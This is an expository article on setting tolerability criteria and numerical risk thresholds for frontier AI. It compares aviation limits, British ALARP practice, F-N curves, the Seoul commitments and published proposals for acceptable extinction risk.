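# Tolerability criteria and numerical thresholds for deciding when to act on AI risk

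## What a trigger for action is and the two ways to set one

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that, once met, requires a stated action. For example, a reservoir operator opens the spillway when the water reaches a marked level, without further deliberation. AI developers and regulators use triggers to determine when a company must add safeguards (measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of a harm) to a system, notify a regulator or hold back a release.

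People who write such rules have two main models, which can give different answers about the same system. One comes from industries such as aviation, where a regulator sets the highest probability it will accept for a given harm. The other developed in British safety regulation, where whoever runs a dangerous activity has to show that its benefits justify the risk and that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable.

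### Estimating a risk and judging it

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. General business standards use the word more loosely. *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guidelines usually cited as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a company's chance of beating its sales target also counts as a risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) keep ISO's sequence of steps but prefer the engineers' definition for AI, because the main aim of managing AI risk is to protect human life and physical integrity.

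Under ISO 31000, an organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and its criteria, meaning how much and what type of risk it may take. It then identifies what could go wrong. Next, in risk analysis, it works out how likely each event is, how bad the consequences would be, how well existing safeguards work and how much confidence these answers deserve. In risk evaluation, it compares the results with its criteria to see where it needs to do more. If it does, it treats the risk, checks whether the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are in place) is acceptable, and treats it further if not.

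Analysis and evaluation should be kept separate. Two engineers can agree that a dam has a one in 50,000 chance of failing in any year and still disagree about whether the village below should accept that risk. More data about the dam won't settle their disagreement. Arguments about AI can easily confuse the two. Someone who calls a model "low risk" may mean that harm is unlikely, or that it is fairly likely but worth risking, and a listener can't tell which without knowing the criterion.

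ISO puts the criteria at the start. This order matters because an organisation that picks its criterion after seeing the estimate can always pick one that it passes. But ISO also calls criteria "dynamic" and wants organisations to keep reviewing them, which leaves some room to change a criterion later to fit an estimate.

Comparing an estimate with a criterion also requires choosing which kind of risk to measure. Most mature safety industries judge inherent and residual risk against a stable baseline. Many AI developers instead look at marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to some stated baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using quite different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A model that adds little risk beyond what a competitor's model already poses may still be dangerous in absolute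 terms, so it can meet a criterion for marginal risk and fail one for absolute risk.

### A limit and a judgement

A risk acceptance criterion is any rule, in numbers or words, for deciding whether someone may take a risk.

A numerical risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood for a given severity of harm. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A manufacturer whose analysis gives three in a billion has to change the design, regardless of how useful the aircraft would be or what the redesign costs.

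A tolerability criterion works more like an argument. For example, a factory owner with a metal press that could crush a worker's hand asks whether the press is worth having at all, and then what else could make it safer. A light curtain that stops the press when a hand crosses the beam costs little compared with the injuries it would prevent, so the owner has to fit one. Rebuilding the line around robots might reduce the risk slightly further but at ruinous expense, so the owner may decline. British regulators call this duty to reduce risk ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

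Criteria for action differ in whether they use numbers or words, and in whether they work as a fixed limit or a reasoned judgement. The aircraft rule is a numerical limit, while the factory owner's reasoning can be entirely in words. A limit can also be set in words, as in Ziosi and colleagues' example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer who finds such a failure has nothing to weigh up. The British tolerability framework combines numbers with judgement. For nuclear plants, regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in ten thousand as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, and risks in between call for reasoned judgement.

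I'd expect most drafting mistakes to come from confusing these two questions.

With a fixed limit, people argue about when to act as they write the rule, whereas a judgement leaves that argument until the day of the decision, when the developer has a launch date and a budget. An outsider can check the result more easily if the trigger uses numbers rather than words. Participants at a 2025 meeting convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, agreed that every threshold rests on value judgements about how safe is safe enough, but the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that a probability can conceal how much a threshold depends on those judgements.

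Limits set in words can be too vague to enforce consistently. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give the example of "meaningful uplift", which AI developers use for the help a model might give to someone building a biological weapon. They think the phrase identifies the right concern but is too loose for consistent enforcement. Although such a limit looks fixed, somebody still has to decide what "meaningful" means. A tolerability criterion would also require them to weigh benefits and work through the available safeguards, but the worded limit does not.

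### Other rules that share the name

AI policy uses several other kinds of threshold, none of which has a universally accepted definition. The table lists the three most common alongside the two kinds of criterion above.

| Kind of rule | What someone has to establish | What follows if the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk threshold | How likely a harm of stated severity is | The risk is over the limit |
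| Tolerability criterion | The risk, the benefits and the cost of further safeguards | The risk is not worth bearing, or a reasonable safeguard is missing |
| Capability threshold | What the system can do in tests | Specified safeguards become necessary; the likelihood of harm remains open |
| Compute threshold | How much computation went into training | The model gets further scrutiny |
| Red line | Whether an act or outcome falls in a forbidden category | Prohibition, whatever the benefits |

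Most leading developers use capability thresholds in practice. These thresholds are a proxy for risk. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what they target, and how well the target's defences work.

Compute thresholds are even less directly tied to harm. The EU's AI Act uses one to identify models for closer attention, as did a US executive order that the White House rescinded in January 2025. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts liked that training computation is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it, while others worried that developers could game the figure and that it would soon go out of date. But the experts widely agreed that nobody should use training computation alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks.

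Red lines come from arms control. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines set outright bans, with no option to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead. People in AI also use the phrase more loosely. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release from May 2024, Beth Barnes of the evaluation group METR applies "red lines" to the points where AI development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". A line that a company may cross once it has adequate safeguards is an ordinary threshold, so a drafter who wants a ban should state it explicitly.

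### What a trigger can require

For ISO, evaluating a risk can lead an organisation to do nothing further, consider treatments, analyse the risk more closely, maintain its existing controls or reconsider its objectives. For an AI system the possible actions run roughly as follows, from mildest to most drastic:

- study the risk further, with more tests or an outside audit
- notify a regulator
- add safeguards, including tighter security around the model, and estimate the residual risk again
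- restrict the release, for example to selected users or to access through the developer's own servers
- delay the release until the residual risk is acceptable
- withdraw a system already in use
- stop developing the system

A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't retrieve one that others have downloaded, so the trigger for a downloadable model has to come before release. Even checking at release may be too late. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first, where outsiders know much less about how decisions are made.

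Experts have not settled which action should follow which trigger. Those in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* did not agree on what companies should do after a threshold is breached. This gap is important because a threshold with no action attached is only a measurement and cannot serve as a trigger.

### The Seoul commitments

The question became pressing for AI companies on 21 May 2024, when sixteen organisations signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set out in it the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless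 adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

The signatories also agreed to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a system was to a breach. They would develop or deploy a system further only if they assessed that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risks that low, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

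A company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. Both a probability of mass casualties and a description of what a model can do would satisfy that wording.

The commitments mix the two traditions in an odd way. The word "intolerable" comes from the tolerability tradition, but the commitments work like a fixed limit, because a company sets a threshold and stays below it. They do not require the company to keep reducing a risk that is already below the threshold, which is most of what ALARP requires in practice. The company also does not have to show that a system's benefits justify the remaining risk.

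At the same summit, 27 nations and the EU also announced that they intended to define their own thresholds before the meeting in France, according to Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments and that twelve companies have published policies. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and companies have continued to make voluntary pledges. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

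### Why AI harms resist a number

A company may choose any measure, but the one aviation uses is hard to apply to AI, partly because there are few past incidents to count. Participants at the OECD meeting raised this problem, and others replied that the nuclear industry was also young when people began discussing thresholds for it. That reply has some force, because nuclear engineers didn't need a long record of meltdowns. They could break an accident into smaller failures, of pumps and valves for example, and combine the probabilities. But that method works only if engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for large language models, whose decision logic is opaque and whose errors can be hard to spot in the output. Incident records are also of limited help, because the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities typically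 have no record of whether AI played a part.

Attackers also change their methods once a safeguard blocks them, whereas a valve corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone has installed a backup. An estimate of how often attacks succeed can therefore become outdated because of the safeguard it was meant to justify. AI can also change how many people are able to attack, how often each of them tries, and how likely each step is to work, all at the same time. As attackers begin to use AI routinely, researchers also lose the baseline of unaided attacks they need to measure AI's contribution.

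General-purpose systems have so many uses that it is hard to decide what unit a probability limit should apply to. The aviation limit is a rate per flight-hour, and a flight-hour is much the same on any airliner. An hour of using a language model might be spent on homework, medical questions or searching a power company's software for weaknesses. Limits per conversation, per user and per year would be different rules, and a tiny rate of harm per conversation can still mean a great many harms across a billion users.

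Finally, the harms have no agreed unit. Raman and colleagues' definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Deaths can be counted and losses priced, but there is no accepted way to compare either with widespread discrimination or a loss of public trust. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured safety arguments for AI, observes that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The paper offers ALARP as a way to ease the problem. ALARP probably cannot do so alone, because it excuses a safeguard only when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm prevented, and no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm. Somebody would still have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, or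 stop weighing cost against harm and cap the catastrophe's probability instead.

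## Setting a numerical limit on risk

A numerical limit such as "no more than one in a million" also needs to specify what must not happen, to whom and over what period. Raman and colleagues think a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Most of the work of meeting that standard comes before choosing a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), whose paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* has the same title as the OECD's, found no good general guidance on defining a limit. They therefore compared the limits used in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous goods, and identified the choices a drafter has to make.

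### Which harms, over what time and place

Setting a numerical limit on risk starts with choosing which harms to count. Deaths are the easiest to count, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin there, provided they don't neglect discrimination or disinformation merely because these are harder to measure. A limit on one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit on all kinds together, since it covers only part of the total risk.

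The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, limits the expected number of public casualties from each commercial rocket launch it licenses. It used to set separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast waves, each at 30 in a million. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged them into a single limit of 1 in 10,000, slightly above the old total of 90 in a million. At the new limit, 10,000 launches would cause one public casualty on average. A launch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one casualty is exactly at the limit, and so is a launch with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a thousand.

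The new limit is also looser than it looks, because FAA states it to one significant figure. An estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a company that commented on the draft, objected that this put the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. FAA answered that launch estimates are too rough for a second digit to be meaningful, because valid methods put the chance of failure for one Delta II launch anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the rounding should favour the launch company. ACTA had also suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which also has one significant figure but would in effect have capped estimates at 95 in a million. Anyone drafting a limit for AI, where estimates are even rougher, should state how to round.

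A risk limit can omit a harm because the regulator has no legal authority over it. The FAA may license only deliberate re-entries, so its limits do not cover the danger from a capsule that fails in orbit and later falls out of control. With AI, the scope problem is mostly deciding which harms to attribute to a system. A drafter could borrow the lawyers' "but for" test and count every harm that would not have happened without the model, but this would include a vast number of cases where the model played a trivial part. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a narrower rule, which counts only harms that come directly from developing, deploying or using the system. It would cover an attacker's misuse of a model but not the hardship of workers displaced by AI.

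The period that a limit covers matters just as much. Aviation limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at that limit has a yearly chance of three in a million, and a fleet of 10,000 would suffer one catastrophic failure about every 33 years. For AI, a one-year period would fit companies' planning cycle, but building a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack that a model made possible could happen after the year ends. Drafters can avoid this by limiting the harm that a year's use eventually causes, instead of the harm that occurs within the year.

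The US nuclear safety goals apply to individual risk within one mile of the plant and societal risk within 50 miles. An AI developer with customers everywhere has no comparable boundary.

### One person or many at once

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular exposed person dies, and societal risk is the yearly chance of a single event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this distinction to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought the two measures reflected ways of valuing safety that often conflict. A pipeline through sparsely populated land poses little societal risk, but a family beside it may face a high individual risk.

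Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, surveyed both kinds of limit in 2020 for the country's railway regulator. The US nuclear safety goals, which date from 1983, include an individual and a societal limit. Under the individual goal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of accidental death for people near a plant. That existing risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is 5 in 10 million a year. The societal goal, which is stated in words, is that the risk from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

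An individual limit alone would be a poor guide to the largest AI risks. Many regulators use a limit of 1 in a million a year. If an AI system exposed all eight billion people alive to exactly that risk, the limit would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. That could mean 8,000 separate deaths every year, or a 1 in a million chance each year that everybody dies and no deaths otherwise. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so regulators would need a societal limit to distinguish them.

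### Added risk and its baseline

The individual goal for US nuclear plants limits marginal risk, meaning the risk a plant adds to the dangers people already face. Koessler and colleagues would generally use marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

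Choosing the baseline is harder, and for many AI risks Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether it should include the AI systems already in use. A baseline that rises with each new release lets risk build up. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk from the models already available. If ten models each add the full amount, the total rises by 1 in 10,000 a year even though every model complied. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers may include the systems they expect rivals to release, each company could behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

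A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a stated year, prevents this drift, but it will go out of date. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) notes that the absolute figures people quote for the US nuclear safety goals still rest on background risks from the 1980s. An outdated baseline seems a lesser problem than a drifting one, because anyone can see that a figure from the 1980s is old, while a drifting baseline looks current at every step.

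### Limits for accidents of different sizes

Regulators usually want large accidents to be rarer than small ones, so a single number won't do for societal risk. Instead they draw a line on a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom. Up the side is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Engineers call this an F-N curve, and the limit usually has the form

F(N) ≤ C/N^a

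Here C sets the height of the line, and a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get bigger. An accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer if a = 1, and a hundred times rarer if a = 2. The Dutch limit for fixed installations has C = 1 in 1,000 and a = 2, so it permits an accident killing ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one killing 100 or more once in ten million years.

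Along a line with a = 1, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute as many expected deaths as accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000, so engineers typically call that slope "risk neutral". With a = 2, each tenfold larger range of accident sizes contributes only a tenth as many expected deaths as the range below it, so the limit is much stricter for disasters. People don't entirely agree on the labels, though. According to Sandia, the International Maritime Organization recommends a = 1 to express risk aversion.

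### The British criterion, extended to everyone alive

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets one of the best-known limits on societal risk. The risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE cautions that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

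HSE's criterion is a single point on the graph, and it refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other numbers of deaths. With a = 1, the point fixes C at 50 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 100. Putting in eight billion deaths gives

F(8 billion) ≤ 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in a trillion a year

or one extinction in 800 billion years, which is nearly sixty times the age of the universe.

No one could show from an operating record that a system met this limit, and the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far larger than the limit itself. An argument that the harm cannot happen at all might be enough. Physicists at Los Alamos came close to such an argument in the 1940s, when they showed from well-established principles that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Without a similar argument for AI, the limit would in practice ban any system that might conceivably cause extinction.

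The figure is more useful as a check on consistency. Someone who would accept a one in a million yearly chance of extinction from AI is accepting 800,000 times the limit on the extended British line. They would have to point to benefits that a chemical plant doesn't offer, or explain why the line shouldn't extend to extinction.

There are decent reasons not to extend the curve this far. Hong Kong and the Belgian authorities stop their curves at 1,000 deaths and forbid anything that could kill more. The slope is also a guess at this scale. With a = 2, the same British starting point gives about 8 in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), which is 160 million times stricter. Both figures also count only the deaths of people now alive and leave out any other loss from extinction.

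The table shows how much the units of real limits differ.

| Activity | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failures that prevent safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour |
| Nuclear reactor accidents (US) | 5 in 10 million | Yearly chance of death for an average person near the plant |
| Commercial rocket launches (US) | 1 in 10,000 | Expected public casualties per launch |
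| Major industrial sites (Britain) | 1 in 5,000 | Yearly frequency of accidents killing 50 or more, per site |
| Fixed installations (Netherlands) | 1 in 10 million | Yearly frequency of accidents killing 100 or more, per installation |
| Dangerous goods in road tunnels (Switzerland) | 1 in a billion | Yearly frequency of accidents killing 1,000 or more, per 100 metres |

### Where the numbers come from

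Sandia states that no mathematical model can determine whether a level of risk is acceptable. Regulators still need a numerical limit, and Koessler and colleagues identify three main sources for one: risks that people already accept, limits in other industries, and cost-benefit analysis.

Driving is the usual example of an accepted risk. Sandia puts the chance of dying on the road at about 8 in 100,000 a year. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it. Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. By that ratio, the figure for an imposed risk would be about 8 in 100 million a year. Many of the people an AI-assisted attack could kill will never have chosen to use the system, so the lower figure is the fairer comparison. It is also more than ten times stricter than the 1 in a million that many regulators use for individual risk.

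That popular figure seems to owe much to the second method, copying. The FAA also copied its launch limit. It took 30 in a million from the Air Force, which raised its own limit to 100 in a million in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches. NASA adopted the new figure that year, and the FAA eventually did too. Copying a limit is reasonable when its source has the experience, as the Air Force did. AI developers have no comparable agency to copy, and a limit from another industry reflects that industry's balance of benefits and dangers.

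FAA refused to go further when the rocket company Blue Origin asked for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Blue Origin argued that government ranges had sometimes waived their limits up to that level. FAA replied that a standing limit should be stricter than what a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances. This principle is useful for AI too, because without it every exception becomes an argument for a weaker rule.

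Few regulators have used the third method systematically, but Koessler and colleagues found one notable exception in shipping. Maritime regulators took aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and calculated its benefit per death. They then applied the same ratio to ships, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a bad measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance never reaches the company whose system helped make it. Even so, Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

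### Why limits for 1,000 deaths differ so much

Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 100 billion a year in Switzerland to 1 in a million a year in Britain. They cite a survey by Sandia, but its formula for the lower British line, 1 in 10,000 divided by the number of deaths, gives 1 in 10 million. The British limit is 10,000 or 100,000 times the Swiss one, depending on which British figure is used.

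Britain and Switzerland each set an upper line above which they treat the risk of transporting dangerous goods as intolerable. At 1,000 deaths, the British line is at 1 in 10,000 a year and the Swiss line is at 1 in a billion, so the British limit is 100,000 times higher. A factor of 1,000 comes from the slope, since Britain uses a = 1 and Switzerland uses a = 2. The remaining factor of 100 comes from C, and may reflect what each line covers more than any difference in caution. The British line applies to whole communities near roads, railways and ports, whereas the Swiss line applies to a fixed installation or to 100 metres of road tunnel. A ten-kilometre tunnel has 100 such sections, and adding up their limits gives the whole tunnel the same value of C as the British line.

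Swiss and British officials could agree on the limit for a single death in a tunnel and still set limits for a disaster that differ by a factor of a thousand. "The Swiss number" is therefore of very little use for AI without its slope and the 100-metre length it applies to.

### Sharing one limit among many developers

The unit causes the same trouble when many companies contribute to one risk. Suppose a government decides that the yearly chance of an AI-caused disaster killing 1,000 or more people must stay below 1 in 10,000 across the whole industry. There are ten developers with five models each. An equal split works like this:

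- each developer gets 1/10,000 ÷ 10, or 1 in 100,000 a year
- each model gets 1/100,000 ÷ 5, or 2 in a million a year

If the government applied the annual limit of 1 in 10,000 to each model instead of dividing it among them, fifty models at the limit could bring the total risk to about 1 in 200 a year. Adding the chances slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster, so the total is a cautious estimate.

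If every model gets the same allowance, a developer can win a larger share by releasing more models. Sandia warns of a similar incentive in transport, where a limit that grows with distance can reward longer routes. Fixing each developer's share first, as in the example, removes the incentive to release more models. If ten more developers arrive with five models each, the allowance per model falls to 1 in a million, and models that passed last year may now fail unless the government held part of the total allowance in reserve. Downloaded models also keep using up their share after the developer has moved on to the next version.

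Dividing the risk allowance equally may also be a poor idea in itself. A widely used medical assistant arguably deserves a larger share than a novelty chatbot, but someone would then have to rank products by their worth, which can't be done by formula.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues give a sample limit without filling in the numbers. Under it, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause "X amount" of damage must not rise by more than "Y percentage points". Companies have been no more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one developer because readers have to infer its tolerance for risk from descriptions of dangerous capabilities. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity.

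*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses cost-benefit analysis to set a limit on p(doom), slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. If the danger comes only once, at the moment AI takes over, the paper finds the risk acceptable below 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. If the danger is continuous and grows as people become richer, it finds no level acceptable. The paper also calculates that, if nobody can halt AI development, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

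A limit of 0.28% is very loose by the standards of safety engineering. The extended British line would permit a risk of about 1 in 8 billion over a whole century, which is roughly 20 million times lower. The two limits differ mainly because the economic calculation weighs the risk against an enormous future gain, while the F-N line counts only deaths. A reader who doubts that AI will bring such a gain, or who thinks a company has no right to risk other people's lives for it, has no reason to accept the 0.28% limit.

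Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, arrives at a limit near the other extreme. Kent was writing about physics experiments rather than AI, but the harm was also human extinction. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of such a catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. This assumes a high tolerance for risk and places no value on future generations. More caution about risk, or any weight on future generations, would make the limit stricter.

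Zamalloa-Chion collected limits from many sectors and concluded that the tolerance for human extinction should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper. For comparison, US structural standards set a target of about 1 in 10 million a year for a sudden and widespread failure of hospitals and other essential buildings. But Zamalloa-Chion does not propose a legal limit, for fear that regulators would get "fake low probabilities" and that AI companies would produce clever arguments for a p(doom) of 1 in 10 billion. This worry is reasonable, because a limit of 1 in a quadrillion encourages made-up estimates unless the regulator has some way to reject them.

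Kent's figure and the economists' differ by a factor of more than a trillion, even before adjusting for one being a yearly limit and the other covering a single event. New data about AI would do little to close the gap, because it comes mostly from disagreement about whether benefits count and what can be traded against human survival.

### Fixing the number in advance

Kent's paper also contains the best example of why people should agree on a limit beforehand. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven in the US began its experiments, two groups of physicists examined the remote possibility that it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Both had theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea, and both also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group at first described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

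Kent multiplied the bounds by the number of people alive. The other group's main bound, 2 in 100 million over the life of the experiment, allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The first group's most conservative bound, even after being tightened to 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. These figures were upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk may well have been zero. After Kent's criticism, the first group withdrew its reassurances and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. There was no agreed limit to compare the bounds with.

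AI companies have a stronger motive than those physicists to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit beforehand makes this harder and helps a company treat different dangers consistently. If cyberattacks and biological weapons have the same limit in expected deaths, the company can see when it is spending its safety budget on the smaller problem. They concede that a fixed limit also gives companies a new reason to produce low estimates.

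The OECD points out that a probability can conceal value judgements. Whoever sets the number has to decide what a life is worth, whether future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor, but readers can't see those decisions in a figure like "2 in a million". Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly each time they release a system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* adds a political reason to make them explicit, arguing that where governments fail to set safety goals by established methods, promoters of AI can lower the standard by substituting the logic of an arms race.

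The reply holds only if the number is published with its reasons. Without them, a figure hides as much as critics say, and it may do more damage than a vague phrase because it looks settled. A figure published with its scope, baseline, slope and source is much easier to challenge. When the FAA published a draft of its launch risk limit, nine commenters responded, and the agency had to defend even its rounding of the figure in print.

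## Judging whether a risk is tolerable

The British tolerability framework grew out of the public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. He thought people had too little information to understand how the industry was regulated. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. In 2001 HSE extended the approach to all the workplace dangers it regulates.

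Both documents contain numerical limits, but keeping a plant under the limit is only the operator's first requirement. Much of the framework covers what else the operator must do.

### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, at the top, an operator must stop the activity or make it safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on. For example, a rescue crew may briefly run such a risk to save lives. In the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, inspectors don't usually ask for further precautions, but the operator must still take any that are reasonably practicable. In the tolerable region between them, an operator may carry on only after assessing the risk properly and reducing it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and must keep checking whether new knowledge or techniques would allow a further reduction.

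HSE distinguishes between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it stands, while those who tolerate it put up with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible. A country can also tolerate a risk that some of its citizens would refuse if they had the choice. A rule that lets a developer release a model because its risk is "acceptable" requires nothing more of the developer, whereas one that calls the risk "tolerable" requires the developer to reassess it whenever a better safeguard appears.

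For one person's risk of death, HSE uses these figures:

| Yearly chance of death | Role in the framework | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept; fishermen and small groups such as divers face more |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
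| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | What a new station can broadly achieve |
| 1 in a million | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region | The risk of electrocution at home |

HSE set the upper limit for workers at the level of risk that the most endangered large groups of workers already faced. It then judged that the public should face no more than a tenth of that risk.

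In practice, most decisions concern the middle region, because risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the average British construction worker had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, about a twentieth of the limit. HSE explains that the limits reflect the activities that are hardest to control, and that risks high enough to reach them usually cause a public outcry anyway.

Whether a risk is tolerable depends on its benefits, but HSE has avoided weighing the largest benefits itself. For nuclear power, it examined only the safeguards and left Parliament to decide whether the electricity was worth the risk. Similarly, it tells its inspectors that they may be unable to reject a design if the essence of a business depends on it, though it expects such cases to be rare. An AI developer that decides for itself that its model's benefits justify the risk to everybody else is making a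 choice that Britain's nuclear regulator left to elected politicians.

### Gross disproportion

ALARP goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a coal mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out the precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The courts have said little on the subject since, so HSE bases its guidance for inspectors on these two judgments.

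As a formula, the operator must adopt a safeguard unless

C > D × B

Here C is the cost of the safeguard, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and D is the disproportion factor. When the harm is death, B is the expected number of deaths prevented multiplied by the value of preventing one.

In 2001 HSE put that value at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. The figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of anybody's life. If an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer. It also reports that transport officials first proposed £500,000 for road schemes, the bottom of the range that studies had suggested, because they didn't want to move too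 far from the value already in use.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and a new shut-off valve would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 25 years. Leaving aside any discount for benefits that arrive later, the sum is:

- deaths prevented: 20 × 1/20,000 × 25 = 0.025
- value of preventing them: 0.025 × £1 million = £25,000

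With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must fit the valve unless it costs more than £250,000. With a factor of 3, the limit is £75,000. The operator would therefore have to fit a £100,000 valve under the first factor but not the second, and the courts have never set a factor.

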